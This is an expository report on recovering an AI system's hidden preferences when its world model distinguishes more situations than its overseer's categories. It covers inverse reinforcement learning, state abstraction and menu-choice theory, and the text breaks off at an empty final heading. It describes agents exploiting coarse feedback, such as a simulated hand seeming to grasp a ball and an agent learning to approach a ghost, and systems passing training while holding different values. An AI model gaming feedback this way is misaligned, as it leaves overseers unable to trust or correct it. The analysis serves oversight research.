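# Recovering an AI system's preferences when its world model is finer than its overseer's categories

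## What it means for a system's world model to be finer than its overseer's categories

People who train an AI system use a limited vocabulary to set its goal, rate its behaviour and record the results. A rater marks an answer "good" or "bad", and the entries in a warehouse log are "delivered" or "not delivered". The system may distinguish far more situations than this vocabulary does, and it may act to bring about some of them and avoid others. Predicting its behaviour in new conditions then requires knowing its preferences among situations that the vocabulary does not distinguish.

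In AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, this belongs to a family of problems about "ontologies". An ontology is the set of things and distinctions that a model of the world contains. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, examines how to connect a system's goals to its ontology so that a change in the ontology doesn't change the goals' effect. It argues that the name "ontology identification problem" covers several different problems. Some concern context, and others concern granularity, the level of detail at which a model describes things. The thesis counts multiple realizability among the granularity problems, meaning that one item in the coarse description can come about in several ways in the fine one. A world model finer than its overseer's categories is a case of this kind.

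### Fine states, categories and preferences

The overseer is the person or process that sets the system's goal, gives it feedback and tries to find out what it prefers. A category is a class of situations that the overseer describes, rates or records in the same way. The system's world model is its internal representation of the possible situations and how likely each is after an action. A fine state is a situation that the world model distinguishes from others.

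Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works in a row of ten squares, and its world model tracks which square it is in and whether each square is clean. The model has 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 fine states. An overseer who records only "all clean" or "not all clean" has two categories. Ten fine states fall under "all clean", one for each position of the robot, and the other 10,230 fall under "not all clean". The map from fine states to categories is many-to-one. Each fine state belongs to exactly one category, but a category can contain many fine states, so knowing the category is not enough to identify the fine state.

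Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding what they do, use maps of this form deliberately. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) study how to shrink a decision problem by treating similar "ground" states as one "abstract" state, so that planning takes less computation. The designer picks a grouping that loses as little as possible. An overseer's categories come instead from ordinary language, from what a camera can see, or from what fits on a form.

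The map is also an idealisation, because real systems may well be finer than their overseers in some places and coarser in others. If an overseer distinguishes keepsakes from junk but the system represents only "objects", one of the system's states would have to fall under two categories at once. Most of the theory deals with systems that are never coarser than their overseers.

In this report, a preference is a disposition to choose one outcome over another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better, which explains choices, while economists who speak of "revealed preference" equate preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. The economists' usage suits AI systems because it doesn't require a view on whether a system makes judgements.

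It has a drawback, which Rubinstein and Salant (2008) illustrate in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*. A man receives the files of two candidates, A and B, piled alphabetically, and chooses A. An observer concludes that he prefers A to B. But the man ignores what is in the files and always takes the one on top. If B's file were on top, he would choose B. He has a stable disposition, but the observer has described it in terms that play no part in producing it. So even someone who wants only to describe dispositions has to ask how the chooser divides up the options.

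If a system's choices are consistent enough, a utility function can represent its preferences. The function assigns a number to each outcome, and the system chooses the option with the highest expected number, which is the average over the option's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In the encyclopedia's holiday example, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would represent the same preferences. The choices determine that Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

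John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists under four conditions. The agent must be able to rank any two lotteries; the ranking must have no cycles; no outcome may be so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every gain; and whatever two lotteries share must not affect which ranks higher. Many people break the last condition in experiments. It is therefore an assumption that a given AI system maximises expected utility, and everything below about averages depends on it.

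### Why a category's value is an average

Suppose a system can bring about a category but cannot settle which of its fine states will result. Choosing the category is then like taking a lottery ticket whose prizes are the fine states. Call the probability of a fine state, given its category and the particular situation, its share. The shares within a category add up to one, and the category is worth to the system

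V(c, s) = Σ P(f | c, s) × u(f),

where s is the situation, u(f) is the value of fine state f, P(f | c, s) is its share, and the sum runs over the fine states that fall under category c.

Except for notation, this is the formula that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for the desirability of any proposition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, rain can come with or without a trip to the beach, so its desirability depends on how desirable each of these outcomes would be and how probable each is if it rains. Jeffrey's theory includes a condition called Averaging, which says that no proposition can be better than all the ways it could come true, or worse than all of them. A category's value to the system must likewise lie between the values of its best and worst fine states. Where it lies depends on the shares, which change with the situation,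 so the question of how much the system values a category may have no answer unless the situation is specified.

The shares in the formula are those in the system's world model. An overseer could estimate them by counting cases if that model is accurate. Otherwise, the system will act on shares that differ from the real frequencies. The shares can also depend on how the system acts. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) is about evaluating one policy (a rule for choosing actions) with data from another. It weights each ground state within its group by how often a given policy visits it, divided by the total for the group, so the weights change with the policy. A system that gains control over how an outcome comes about will shift the shares towards the fine states it values most.

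None of this matters when the fine states in a category are all worth the same to the system, because the weights then drop out. The same paper ensures this by considering only groupings whose members have the same reward distribution. It also doesn't matter while the shares stay fixed, because a fixed average behaves like a single value. Small differences in value are tolerable too, but only within a narrow range. Abel and colleagues prove that if a designer groups states only when the value of each action, with optimal play afterwards, differs by at most ε between them, then planning with the groups loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². Here γ is the discount factor applied to later rewards, and rewards run from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, and the bound already reaches 10 when ε is 0.05, so the guarantee is useful only for near-duplicates.

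### An illustration: tidying a room

An invented example shows how unequal fine states affect an overseer's records. A household system decides whether to have a room tidied, and the overseer records each room as "tidied" or "left". The system's world model distinguishes between tidying by storing the room's contents and tidying by throwing them away. The system values storing at 10, throwing away at 2 and leaving the room alone at 5. It cannot choose how the room is tidied, which depends on features of the house such as cupboard space, but it knows the probability of each method.

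| House | Share of tidying that is storing | Value of "tidied" | Value of "left" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much cupboard space | 80% | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 | 5 | tidied |
| Little cupboard space | 20% | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 | 5 | left |

For the system, the value of "left" is 3/8 of the way from the value of throwing away to the value of storing. The system therefore has the room tidied when storing makes up more than 3/8 of tidying, and leaves the room as it is when storing makes up less.

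The overseer's records show the system reversing its choice between the same two options, taking "tidied" in one house and "left" in the other. The system has the same utility function in both houses and is not indifferent in either. Someone who reads the records at face value might mistakenly call it erratic, or enter a tie and conclude that it does not care.

Choice theorists have discussed such reversals since the 1950s. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell one from Luce and Raiffa (1957). A diner offered steak or fish orders fish. The waiter then says that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the diner changes his order to steak. This violates Chernoff's condition, among the weakest consistency requirements in the field, under which someone who picks fish over steak from a short menu should not pick steak over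 fish from a longer one. But the diner has a good reason to switch, because only good restaurants serve snails and a mediocre restaurant would ruin a steak. In the terms used here, "steak" is a category containing both good and ruined steaks, and the longer menu made a good one more likely. The household system is even closer to another of their cases, in which a consumer chooses cold salad over hot soup in warm weather and soup over salad in cold weather. The menu stays the same in that case, but the weather changes, and the description of the options omits it.

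The usual remedy is to describe the options more fully. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice under uncertainty requires outcomes to be specific in every way that matters to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who likes lemonade better on hot days, for whom the outcome must be "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather" rather than just "I drink lemonade this weekend". By that standard, "tidied" is too coarse to count as an outcome. The inconsistency disappears once the overseer replaces it with "stored" and "thrown away".

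However, describing the options in enough detail makes any pattern of choice consistent, so calling the system consistent no longer rules anything out. The encyclopedia describes two replies. One restricts the distinctions an agent may draw, either to those that give the simplest account of all its preferences together or to those that are reasonable. The other accepts that no choice could refute the theory, and uses it to organise what an agent wants and believes. An overseer who hopes to learn something from a reversal needs the first reply. The household system is consistent because the example stipulates it, but the same two log entries could have come from random choices.

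The same choice can come from a preference or from a mistaken belief. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) examines this ambiguity by asking participants to explain where a simulated agent went to eat, without telling them whether the agent's beliefs were accurate. Some explanations cited a preference for one donut shop over another, and others cited a false belief that a noodle shop was open. A computer model that inferred beliefs and preferences together agreed with the participants on the three most plausible explanations. Explanations by preference and by false belief both rated above explanations by inconsistency over time. So people faced with an odd choice readily look for a hidden belief or preference before they call the chooser inconsistent. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell them which of the two explains the choice.

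### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Three different tasks involve a utility function and two mismatched descriptions of the world: stating a goal for a system, learning the overseer's own values, and finding out what a trained system prefers. Writers on the subject conflate them, but solving one can leave the others unsolved.

Stating a goal such as "tidy the room" so that a system with a finer world model can pursue it as the overseer meant it requires translating the overseer's categories into fine states. Learning the overseer's values means inferring what the overseer wants from what they say and do, which is the subject of *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025). In the paper's model, a person's ontology assigns each course of events a list of numbers, one for the extent to which each feature the person cares about is present. The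 value of the events to that person is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by how much the person likes the feature. But a person who gives feedback reacts to the features they believe are present. If an evaluator praises a robot hand because it seems to be grasping a ball, and the designer knows the evaluator believes this, the designer can credit the praise to grasping, whatever the hand was really doing.

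In the opposite problem, the overseer tries to infer what the trained system prefers. Suppose designers learned for certain that the people in the house want their things stored. They would know what the system ought to value, but they would be no closer to knowing whether the system they had already trained values storing at 10 and throwing away at 2, or the reverse.

Training rewards the system for pursuing the stated goal, but this closes the gap only as far as the feedback distinguishes between fine states. Suppose the overseer rewards every "tidied" and penalises every "left", and all the training takes place in houses where 80% of tidying is storing. These systems would all earn full reward: the system from the table, one that values any tidied room at 8, and one that values storing at 2 and throwing away at 20. The third passes because its average for tidying, 5.6, is above the 5 it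 assigns to leaving the room alone. Feedback does rule out some systems, such as one that values storing at 2 and throwing away at 10, whose average of 3.6 would make it leave the rooms alone. But it tests only the average at the training proportions. Of the three systems that pass, the first would leave the room alone in a house with few cupboards, and the third would throw everything away if it could choose the method.

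Feedback that misses a distinction can also push a system towards the wrong fine state, and Lang and Forré collect examples. The robot hand comes from a real 2017 simulation, in which evaluators watching a video sometimes believed that the hand was grasping the ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and rewarded that. In a 2024 experiment, an artificial overseer could not tell whether an agent had reached a diamond, which was supposed to count as good, or a ghost, which was supposed to count as bad, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. These are small simulated settings, and the researchers designed the overseer in the ghost experiment to miss the difference. The two cases show that coarse feedback can train the wrong behaviour. To learn the agent's preferences, we would also need to know whether it would pick the ghost over the diamond or responds to both alike, and we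 cannot tell that from the training record.

### Three kinds of evidence

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* lists ways to find out what ontology an agent has, and they apply to preferences as well. One can ask the agent, which works if it is honest, has a language and divides up the world roughly as the questioner does. One can watch what it does, as people do with animals, but this leaves a lot of ambiguity, such as whether a dog loves its owner. With an AI system, one might also look inside, though according to the essay this could prove too hard, or the idea might not even make sense.

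Some researchers think an overseer can solve for a system's hidden values from its choices, given reversals like the one in the tidying log across enough situations with known shares. Others reply that several combinations of belief and value will always fit the same choices. The system's answers are also evidence, but feedback has already shaped the system, possibly into saying whatever its evaluator would believe. Researchers disagree about whether any feedback scheme can make a system honest about matters the evaluator cannot check. Some expect a system's internals to reveal aims that never show in its choices. That expectation depends on how far learned systems share human concepts and on whether a system such as a language model has a single ranking of outcomes to find.

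## The case that choices in varied situations reveal preferences

An overseer can try to work out a system's values from its choices using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in each state, and the agent tries to maximise the total over time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect some ambiguity in any such inference, because people and machines can have several reasons for doing the same thing. They add that the inference needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an agent's rewards lead to its actions. The theorems below assume that this model is correct and that the agent's beliefs are accurate. Critics of the approach dispute both assumptions.

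### Why one environment is not enough

In this literature, an environment is everything about a task except the rewards: the states, the actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reasons why behaviour in a single environment does not determine the reward function.

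Some of the ambiguity is harmless because the zero and the unit are as arbitrary for rewards as they are for utilities. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh prove that two reward functions on the same states lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment if and only if they are identical once each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An observer who knows the rewards up to scale and shift therefore knows everything about them that could affect a choice.

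Indifference is a harder problem because no number of observations can rule it out. An agent that values every state equally has no reason to choose one action over another, so it might do anything, including exactly what the observer saw. Amin and Singh therefore count a method as successful if it is right about every agent that does not value all states equally, whatever answer it gives for agents that do.

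The ambiguity that matters is between reward functions that lead to the same behavior in the current environment but different behavior in others. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid of squares always takes the shortest path to square x. Square x may be the only one with a reward, or square y may have a smaller reward, so that the agent goes through y whenever a shortest path to x passes through it. Both explanations fit everything the agent does. If the observer moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, an agent that also values y may stop there, and the distance at which it switches shows how the two rewards compare.

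Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem in 2000, showed that a policy is optimal exactly when the rewards satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which the observer can compute from the environment and the policy. Geometrically, the reward functions that fit behaviour in one environment fill a region with flat sides. Most earlier methods chose one reward function from that region by a rule of thumb, such as preferring rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Behaviour in a second environment adds inequalities, which can shrink the region.

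### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh first suppose that the observer can build any environment on a fixed set of states. To find the best state, the observer pairs the states and lets the agent choose, in each state, between staying and moving to the paired state. One environment can hold all the pairs, so the agent's choices in it eliminate half of the candidates. By repeating this with the remaining candidates, the observer can find the best of 1,000 states in ten environments, and the worst in another ten.

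In every other state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The observer raises α for that state in the next environment if the agent gambles, and lowers it if the agent stays. Each round halves the range of possible values for each state, so after seven rounds the observer knows every value to within a hundredth of the distance between worst and best. The same lottery method placed Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, but here it runs on every state at once. Fewer than thirty environments are enough for 1,000 states, and the number grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error.

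The assumptions are demanding. The agent must act optimally in every environment, and its rewards must depend only on the state and stay the same throughout. The observer must know the transition probabilities and see what the agent would do in every state. The observer must also use the agent's own list of states.

Amin and Singh acknowledge that unlimited control over the environment is unrealistic, and also consider an observer who can choose only from a restricted set of environments. They prove that a greedy strategy, which always picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining reward functions, needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible plan. They also ran simulations on 10 × 10 mazes in which the observer could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. With a single maze, even the best of more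 than a thousand combinations of maze and settings left an error above 5 in the reward of some square. With an error that large, the observer can't even establish that the best square is worth ten times as much as the next best.

### Agents that do not always take the best action

An agent that always takes its best action shows which action it prefers but not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that randomise instead. Besides its rewards, such an agent receives a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping its actions unpredictable. Its best policy is to take action a in state s with probability

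π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ),

where Q(s,a) is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of what follows, and V(s) is the value of being in s. Better actions are more frequent, and the ratio of two frequencies gives the difference between their Q-values.

This is much richer evidence, but in one environment it still isn't enough. Writing f(s,a) for the reward and T(s′|s,a) for the probability that the action leads to s′, the formula rearranges to

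f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′).

An observer who watches for long enough can estimate π and T by counting, but V remains unknown. Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of V gives a reward function f that would produce exactly the observed behaviour. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action frequencies in each state add up to one, so they provide only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom.

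Q combines immediate rewards with prospects. A taxi driver who waits at the airport may like it there, or may expect a good fare. If we could watch the same driver on a day when she cared less about the future, we could begin to tell the two apart. Cao and colleagues prove that if an observer sees behaviour under the same rewards but with two different discount factors, or with sufficiently different transition probabilities, the observer can recover the rewards up to a single added constant. The transition probabilities are sufficiently different if no changes to the two value functions, other than adding constants, cancel in every state and for every action. This gives one equation for each pair of state and action, and two unknowns for each state, so the requirement usually holds if the actions have varied enough effects.

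Here too the observer must know the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factors. The observer must also know λ, which is why the result fixes the scale of the rewards as well as their order. If the rewards depend only on the state, one environment is enough instead of two for a randomising agent whose actions lead to sufficiently different states.

Cao and colleagues insist on recovering an agent's actual rewards, rather than just any rewards that reproduce its behaviour, because only the actual rewards predict what the agent will do after its environment changes. The economist Robert Lucas made the same criticism in 1976 of models that were fitted to past behaviour and then used to predict the effects of new policies. An overseer needs the actual rewards for the same reason, because systems that earn full reward in training can still have different values.

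There is another ambiguity if rewards can also depend on the state an action leads to. Suppose we assign an arbitrary number Υ(s) to each state s and add γΥ(s′) − Υ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over time the additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on where the agent started. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that the optimal policies therefore stay the same in every environment, so varying the environment can't reveal the difference. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent's discount rate stays the same.

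### When merging states loses nothing

All of this assumes that the observer distinguishes the same states as the agent. An overseer with coarser categories does not, so it needs to know when it can ignore the difference.

In the theory of state abstraction, two states can share a category without loss if, for every action, they give the same reward and the same probability of moving into each category. The fine states they lead to may differ, as long as those fall under the same categories equally often. The standard name for this relation is bisimulation (Rosas 2026, *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*). *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel 2020) gives the example of an agent walking down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. Only the agent's distance along the hallway matters, so all the positions across the hallway at a given distance can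 count as one state. Abel also reports a theorem by Li and colleagues that merging states that meet the equal-reward and equal-transition condition preserves the optimal policy.

If the condition holds, an overseer can apply the recovery theorems to categories as if they were states. It can fail in two ways. First, rewards can differ within a category. The household system values storing things and throwing them away differently, but both count as "tidied". Second, transitions can differ even when rewards are equal. The system might value having things in an open cupboard and in a locked one equally tonight, but the difference will matter to it tomorrow, when it can fetch only the things in the open cupboard.

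If the states are merged anyway, Abel's construction gives the merged state a weighted average of its members' rewards and averages their transition probabilities in the same way. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) uses the same averages for states with different dynamics. The weights correspond to the shares in the tidying example, but the model has one set of weights, chosen in advance, whereas the shares in real houses vary. Abel remarks that even in the simple hallway, once a single row of squares has become one state, no fixed transition probabilities can track every path through the original.

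An overseer can't fully check the condition beforehand. Records of what follows what may show whether the transitions are equal, if the overseer has a finer way to measure them. But whether the rewards are equal depends on the system's values, which the overseer is trying to find. Variation in the shares can help, because if the system reverses its choice when only the shares have changed, the overseer learns that the categories are too coarse.

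### Solving the tidying example

In the two-house example, storing makes up 80% of tidying in the roomy house and 20% in the cramped one. Let a be the system's unknown value for storing and b its value for throwing away. Suppose the overseer knows these shares and knows that "left" is worth the same to the system in both houses.

The reversal alone is enough to rank storing and throwing away. Tidying is worth more than leaving in the roomy house and less in the cramped one, so 0.8a + 0.2b is greater than 0.2a + 0.8b. Subtracting gives 0.6(a − b) > 0, so the system values storing more.

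To find out by how much, the overseer needs numbers. The method is again to offer lotteries between two reference outcomes, say a day switched off, set at 0, and a day spent cleaning the hall, set at 10. Suppose that in the roomy house the system is indifferent between having the room tidied and an 84% chance of the day in the hall (with a 16% chance of being switched off), and that in the cramped house the matching figure is 36%. The overseer can then write

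0.8a + 0.2b = 8.4

0.2a + 0.8b = 3.6.

Adding the equations gives a + b = 12. Subtracting them gives 0.6(a − b) = 4.8, so a − b = 8. So a = 10 and b = 2, the values stipulated in the example. The overseer has recovered them without ever seeing the system choose between storing and throwing away.

Both houses are necessary. With only the roomy house, a = 8 and b = 10 would fit just as well, since 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 is also 8.4, but these values reverse the order of a and b. A system with these values would deserve far less trust with a cupboard than the records from the roomy house suggest. In the cramped house, it would value tidying at 9.6 and choose to have the room tidied, whereas the real system leaves it alone.

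The method extends to any number of fine states. If a category contains n of them, each situation i gives one equation,

Vᵢ = pᵢ₁u₁ + pᵢ₂u₂ + … + pᵢₙuₙ,

where Vᵢ is the measured value of the category, the p's are the known shares and the u's are the values to find. The equations have a single solution exactly when n of the situations have linearly independent shares, meaning that no situation's shares are a weighted combination of the others'. In matrix terms, the table of shares must have rank n. A third house in which half of all tidying is storing would add nothing to the solution here, because its shares are the average of the other two houses' shares.

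Such a house would still be a useful test. If the assumptions hold, the system must value tidying there at 6. If the lotteries give 7 instead, then the overseer has the shares wrong, "stored" combines states that the system distinguishes, or the system doesn't weigh outcomes by their probability. With more situations than fine states, the overseer can therefore find out that an assumption is wrong, whereas the claim that a system is consistent "under some description" can't be tested this way.

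Cao and colleagues prove a condition of the same form for agents with a deadline, using expected times instead of shares. They assume that rewards stay the same at every step, that the observer knows the reward at the end, and that the agent can reach every state in some common number of steps. Each possible sequence of actions gives a list of the expected discounted time the agent spends in each state. The observer can recover the rewards up to a constant if and only if there are as many linearly independent lists as there are states.

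Measurement error is a practical difficulty even if every assumption holds. Suppose each measured value of "tidied" may be off by 0.1. With shares of 80% and 20%, the gap a − b may then be off by 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. With shares of 52% and 48%, the rank condition still holds, but the error could be as large as 0.2/0.04 = 5, when the true gap is 8. Cao and colleagues likewise note that the equations in their own theorem must in practice be well conditioned as well as solvable.

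The other difficulty is the number of situations required. The overseer's category "not all clean" covers 10,230 of the robot vacuum cleaner's fine states, so the overseer would need as many independent situations. Ten would be enough if the system cared only about the number of dirty squares, and many methods do assume that rewards depend on a few features. But the overseer would then be assuming which distinctions the system cares about, which is part of what the overseer is trying to learn.

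An overseer who can control the situations can make up for some of this. They can set up one house where all tidying is storing and another where none is, then read off a and b directly. The equations are for overseers who can observe the shares but not set them. These overseers must still know the shares, and someone who can count how often "tidied" meant "stored" already has words for the difference, even if the log doesn't record it. This leaves open how to handle distinctions for which the overseer has no words.

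### What choices between menus can reveal

Economists have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who chooses between menus now and will pick one item from the chosen menu later. A person who knows what they will want has no use for extra items, but Kreps allows for people who don't know. They never rank a menu below a smaller menu drawn from it, and they may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone.

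Suppose the household system chooses in the morning which containers the room will hold in the afternoon: a box for storing things, a bin for throwing them away, or both. In the afternoon, it will learn whether circumstance A or circumstance B holds in the room, and then use whichever available container it values more. Its world model assigns each circumstance probability 1/2. The overseer has no idea what the system will learn.

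| Menu | Value in A | Value in B | Value in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Bin only | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Box and bin | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The value of a menu is the value of its best item in each circumstance, averaged over circumstances. If the system ranked the box above the bin in every circumstance, adding the bin would not make the menu more valuable. Since the system strictly prefers having both to having either one alone, it must distinguish a circumstance in which it would use the box from one in which it would use the bin. The overseer can conclude this without having words for A and B, which might differ in whether the things are broken or whether their owner has moved out.

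However, choices from menus of definite items can fail to reveal some distinctions. The system might also be able to give things away, and always rank this below storing and above throwing away. Giving away might be nearly as good as storing in one circumstance (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) and nearly as bad as throwing away in another, equally likely one (0.1). The system would pick the same item from any given menu in both, so the overseer would see no sign that there are two circumstances.

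Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, avoid this problem by putting lotteries on the menus. A menu might let the system choose between giving the things away and a lottery with an even chance of storing them or throwing them away. The system would give them away in the circumstance where that is worth 0.9, and take the lottery in the circumstance where giving them away is worth 0.1. Each option alone is worth 0.5 in the morning, but the menu with both is worth 0.7, which reveals the hidden distinction.

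Dekel and colleagues prove that, with menus of this kind, the set of later preferences is essentially unique if each is an expected-utility preference. They call this set the "subjective state space" because the observer derives it from the choices instead of supplying it. In a later corrigendum with Todd Sarver, they gave counterexamples to two of their original characterisations and used stronger axioms to repair those characterisations. In an earlier version of the work, *A Unique Subjective State Space for Unforeseen Contingencies* (Dekel 1997), the space is still minimal but no longer unique if the later preferences need not follow expected utility.

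The probabilities are not unique. If A has probability 1/4 instead of 1/2, with both of its values doubled to 20 and 4, and B has probability 3/4, with its values cut by a third to 0 and 4, the three menus are still worth 5, 4 and 8. The overseer can learn that the system would use the bin in some circumstance, but not whether it thinks that circumstance is likely or merely important. In *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, Sadowski (2009) objects that the earlier menu models in general cannot separate tastes from beliefs.

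The proposed remedy is again to vary the situation. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) lets the choice of menu depend on an event that the observer can also see, and gives an exact condition on those choices under which the beliefs and utilities are both unique. In the example, suppose that on moving days the probability of A rises to 0.8 while the values in each circumstance stay the same. The box is then worth 8, the bin 2.8 and the two together 9.2. To match these figures, the rival account with the doubled values would need probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, which don't add up to one, so the overseer can reject it. This test relies on the values staying fixed while the beliefs change, as the equations for the two houses did.

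An overseer could try the same thing on an AI system by letting it choose which tools to keep for a later task. The overseer could then use the theorems to infer how many circumstances are needed to explain the system's choices and how it would rank the tools in each, but not what the circumstances are. Its choices between menus also couldn't reveal a distinction that it never expects to learn about before it has to pick a tool. The method also requires one stable set of preferences behind the choices, and whether language models have one is disputed. A system that had simply learned to keep its options open would take the larger menu whether or not it could foresee any use for the extra tool.

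## The case that choices alone leave preferences undetermined

Every recovery in the previous section relied on the overseer knowing how the system turns its values into choices and what it expects each choice to lead to. Someone who only watches the system knows neither. If either is unknown, the wrong values can fit every recorded choice, and watching the system in more situations does not solve the problem.

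### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about the preferences of someone who may be irrational in unknown ways. They have humans in mind, but their mathematics applies to anything with a policy. They split an agent's policy π into a reward function R and a planner p, which maps each reward function to a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's behavior if p(R) = π.

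The observer in this setting already knows the environment and what the agent does in every state, so there is nothing left to observe. Even so, every reward function remains possible. Whatever R we pick, some planner turns it into π, if only the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three "degenerate" pairs, which are compatible with any policy whatever. Applied to the household system, they look like this:

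| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the household system |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Returns π for any reward function | Zero everywhere | It wants nothing and acts from fixed habit |
| (p_g, R_π) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | It wants to choose "tidied" in roomy houses and "left" in cramped ones, for its own sake |
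| (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | It dislikes exactly what it does, and always does what it dislikes most |

Negating both the planner and the reward function in any compatible pair, including the true one, also gives a compatible pair. Define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p, −R) returns the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel. In the household example, the negated system has the opposite preferences but makes the same choices as the original. It values storing at −10, throwing away at −2 and leaving the room alone at −5, and it always picks the option with the lowest expected value. In the roomy house, "tidied" has an expected value of −8.4 and "left" has −5, so the system has the room tidied. In the cramped house, "tidied"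 has an expected value of −3.6 and "left" still has −5, so it leaves the room alone.

Adding environments resolved the ambiguity in Amin and Singh's work only because they assumed that the agent acts optimally in all of them. Without that assumption, a new environment only adds states to the policy, and the same constructions fit the extended policy too.

A machine that acts on the wrong reward function can serve an agent badly. Its regret is the difference between the most reward it could have earned for the agent and the reward it did earn. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever a machine does without knowing what the agent wants, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, observation alone can't rule out that reward function.

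Part of this ambiguity is harmless for an overseer who only wants to predict choices, because all compatible pairs return the same policy and so agree about every choice it covers. Their predictions differ when the planner changes and the reward function stays the same. If further training made the household system better at satisfying its preferences, a system with the original values would keep storing things, while one with the negated values would stop acting against them and start throwing things away. The pairs' predictions also differ when the overseer has seen only part of the policy, which is always the case in practice. An overseer who explains the records by fixed habit has no basis for predicting what the system will do in a house that isn't in them.

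### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

When too many hypotheses fit the data, researchers usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a hypothesis's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the hypothesis.

Take any compatible pair (p, R). A program that prints the pair needs only a short addition to apply p to R and print π instead, so π is at most slightly more complex than the pair. And a program that prints π needs only a short addition to print "the planner that always returns π, with zero reward". Putting the two together,

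K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is a small constant. The same reasoning covers the other two degenerate pairs. The true pair can therefore be simpler than the degenerate ones by c at most, which is too little for a preference for simplicity to favour it. The negated pair costs only two minus signs more than the true one, so simplicity can't tell an agent's values from their opposite either.

The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the code for the true pair is "0" and the code for every other pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only those that can express the argument's operations briefly.

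They prove that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair can be, but they only conjecture that the pair a sensible person would endorse is more complex. One of their reasons is that an accurate account of human irrationality has to include many numbers. For example, experimenters have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people disagree about what is rational. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people gave different answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

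This evidence is about people, and the conjecture may be false for some machines. A system that plans by explicit search could have a very short planner, and the true pair might then be as simple as the degenerate ones. But the true pair would then only tie with them, and with the negated pair as well.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. If we also count running time, the pair (p_π, 0) is still about as simple as π itself. If we require the planner and the reward function to be equally complex, we exclude the three pairs in the table, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some states and another in the rest.

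### A second solution to the tidying example

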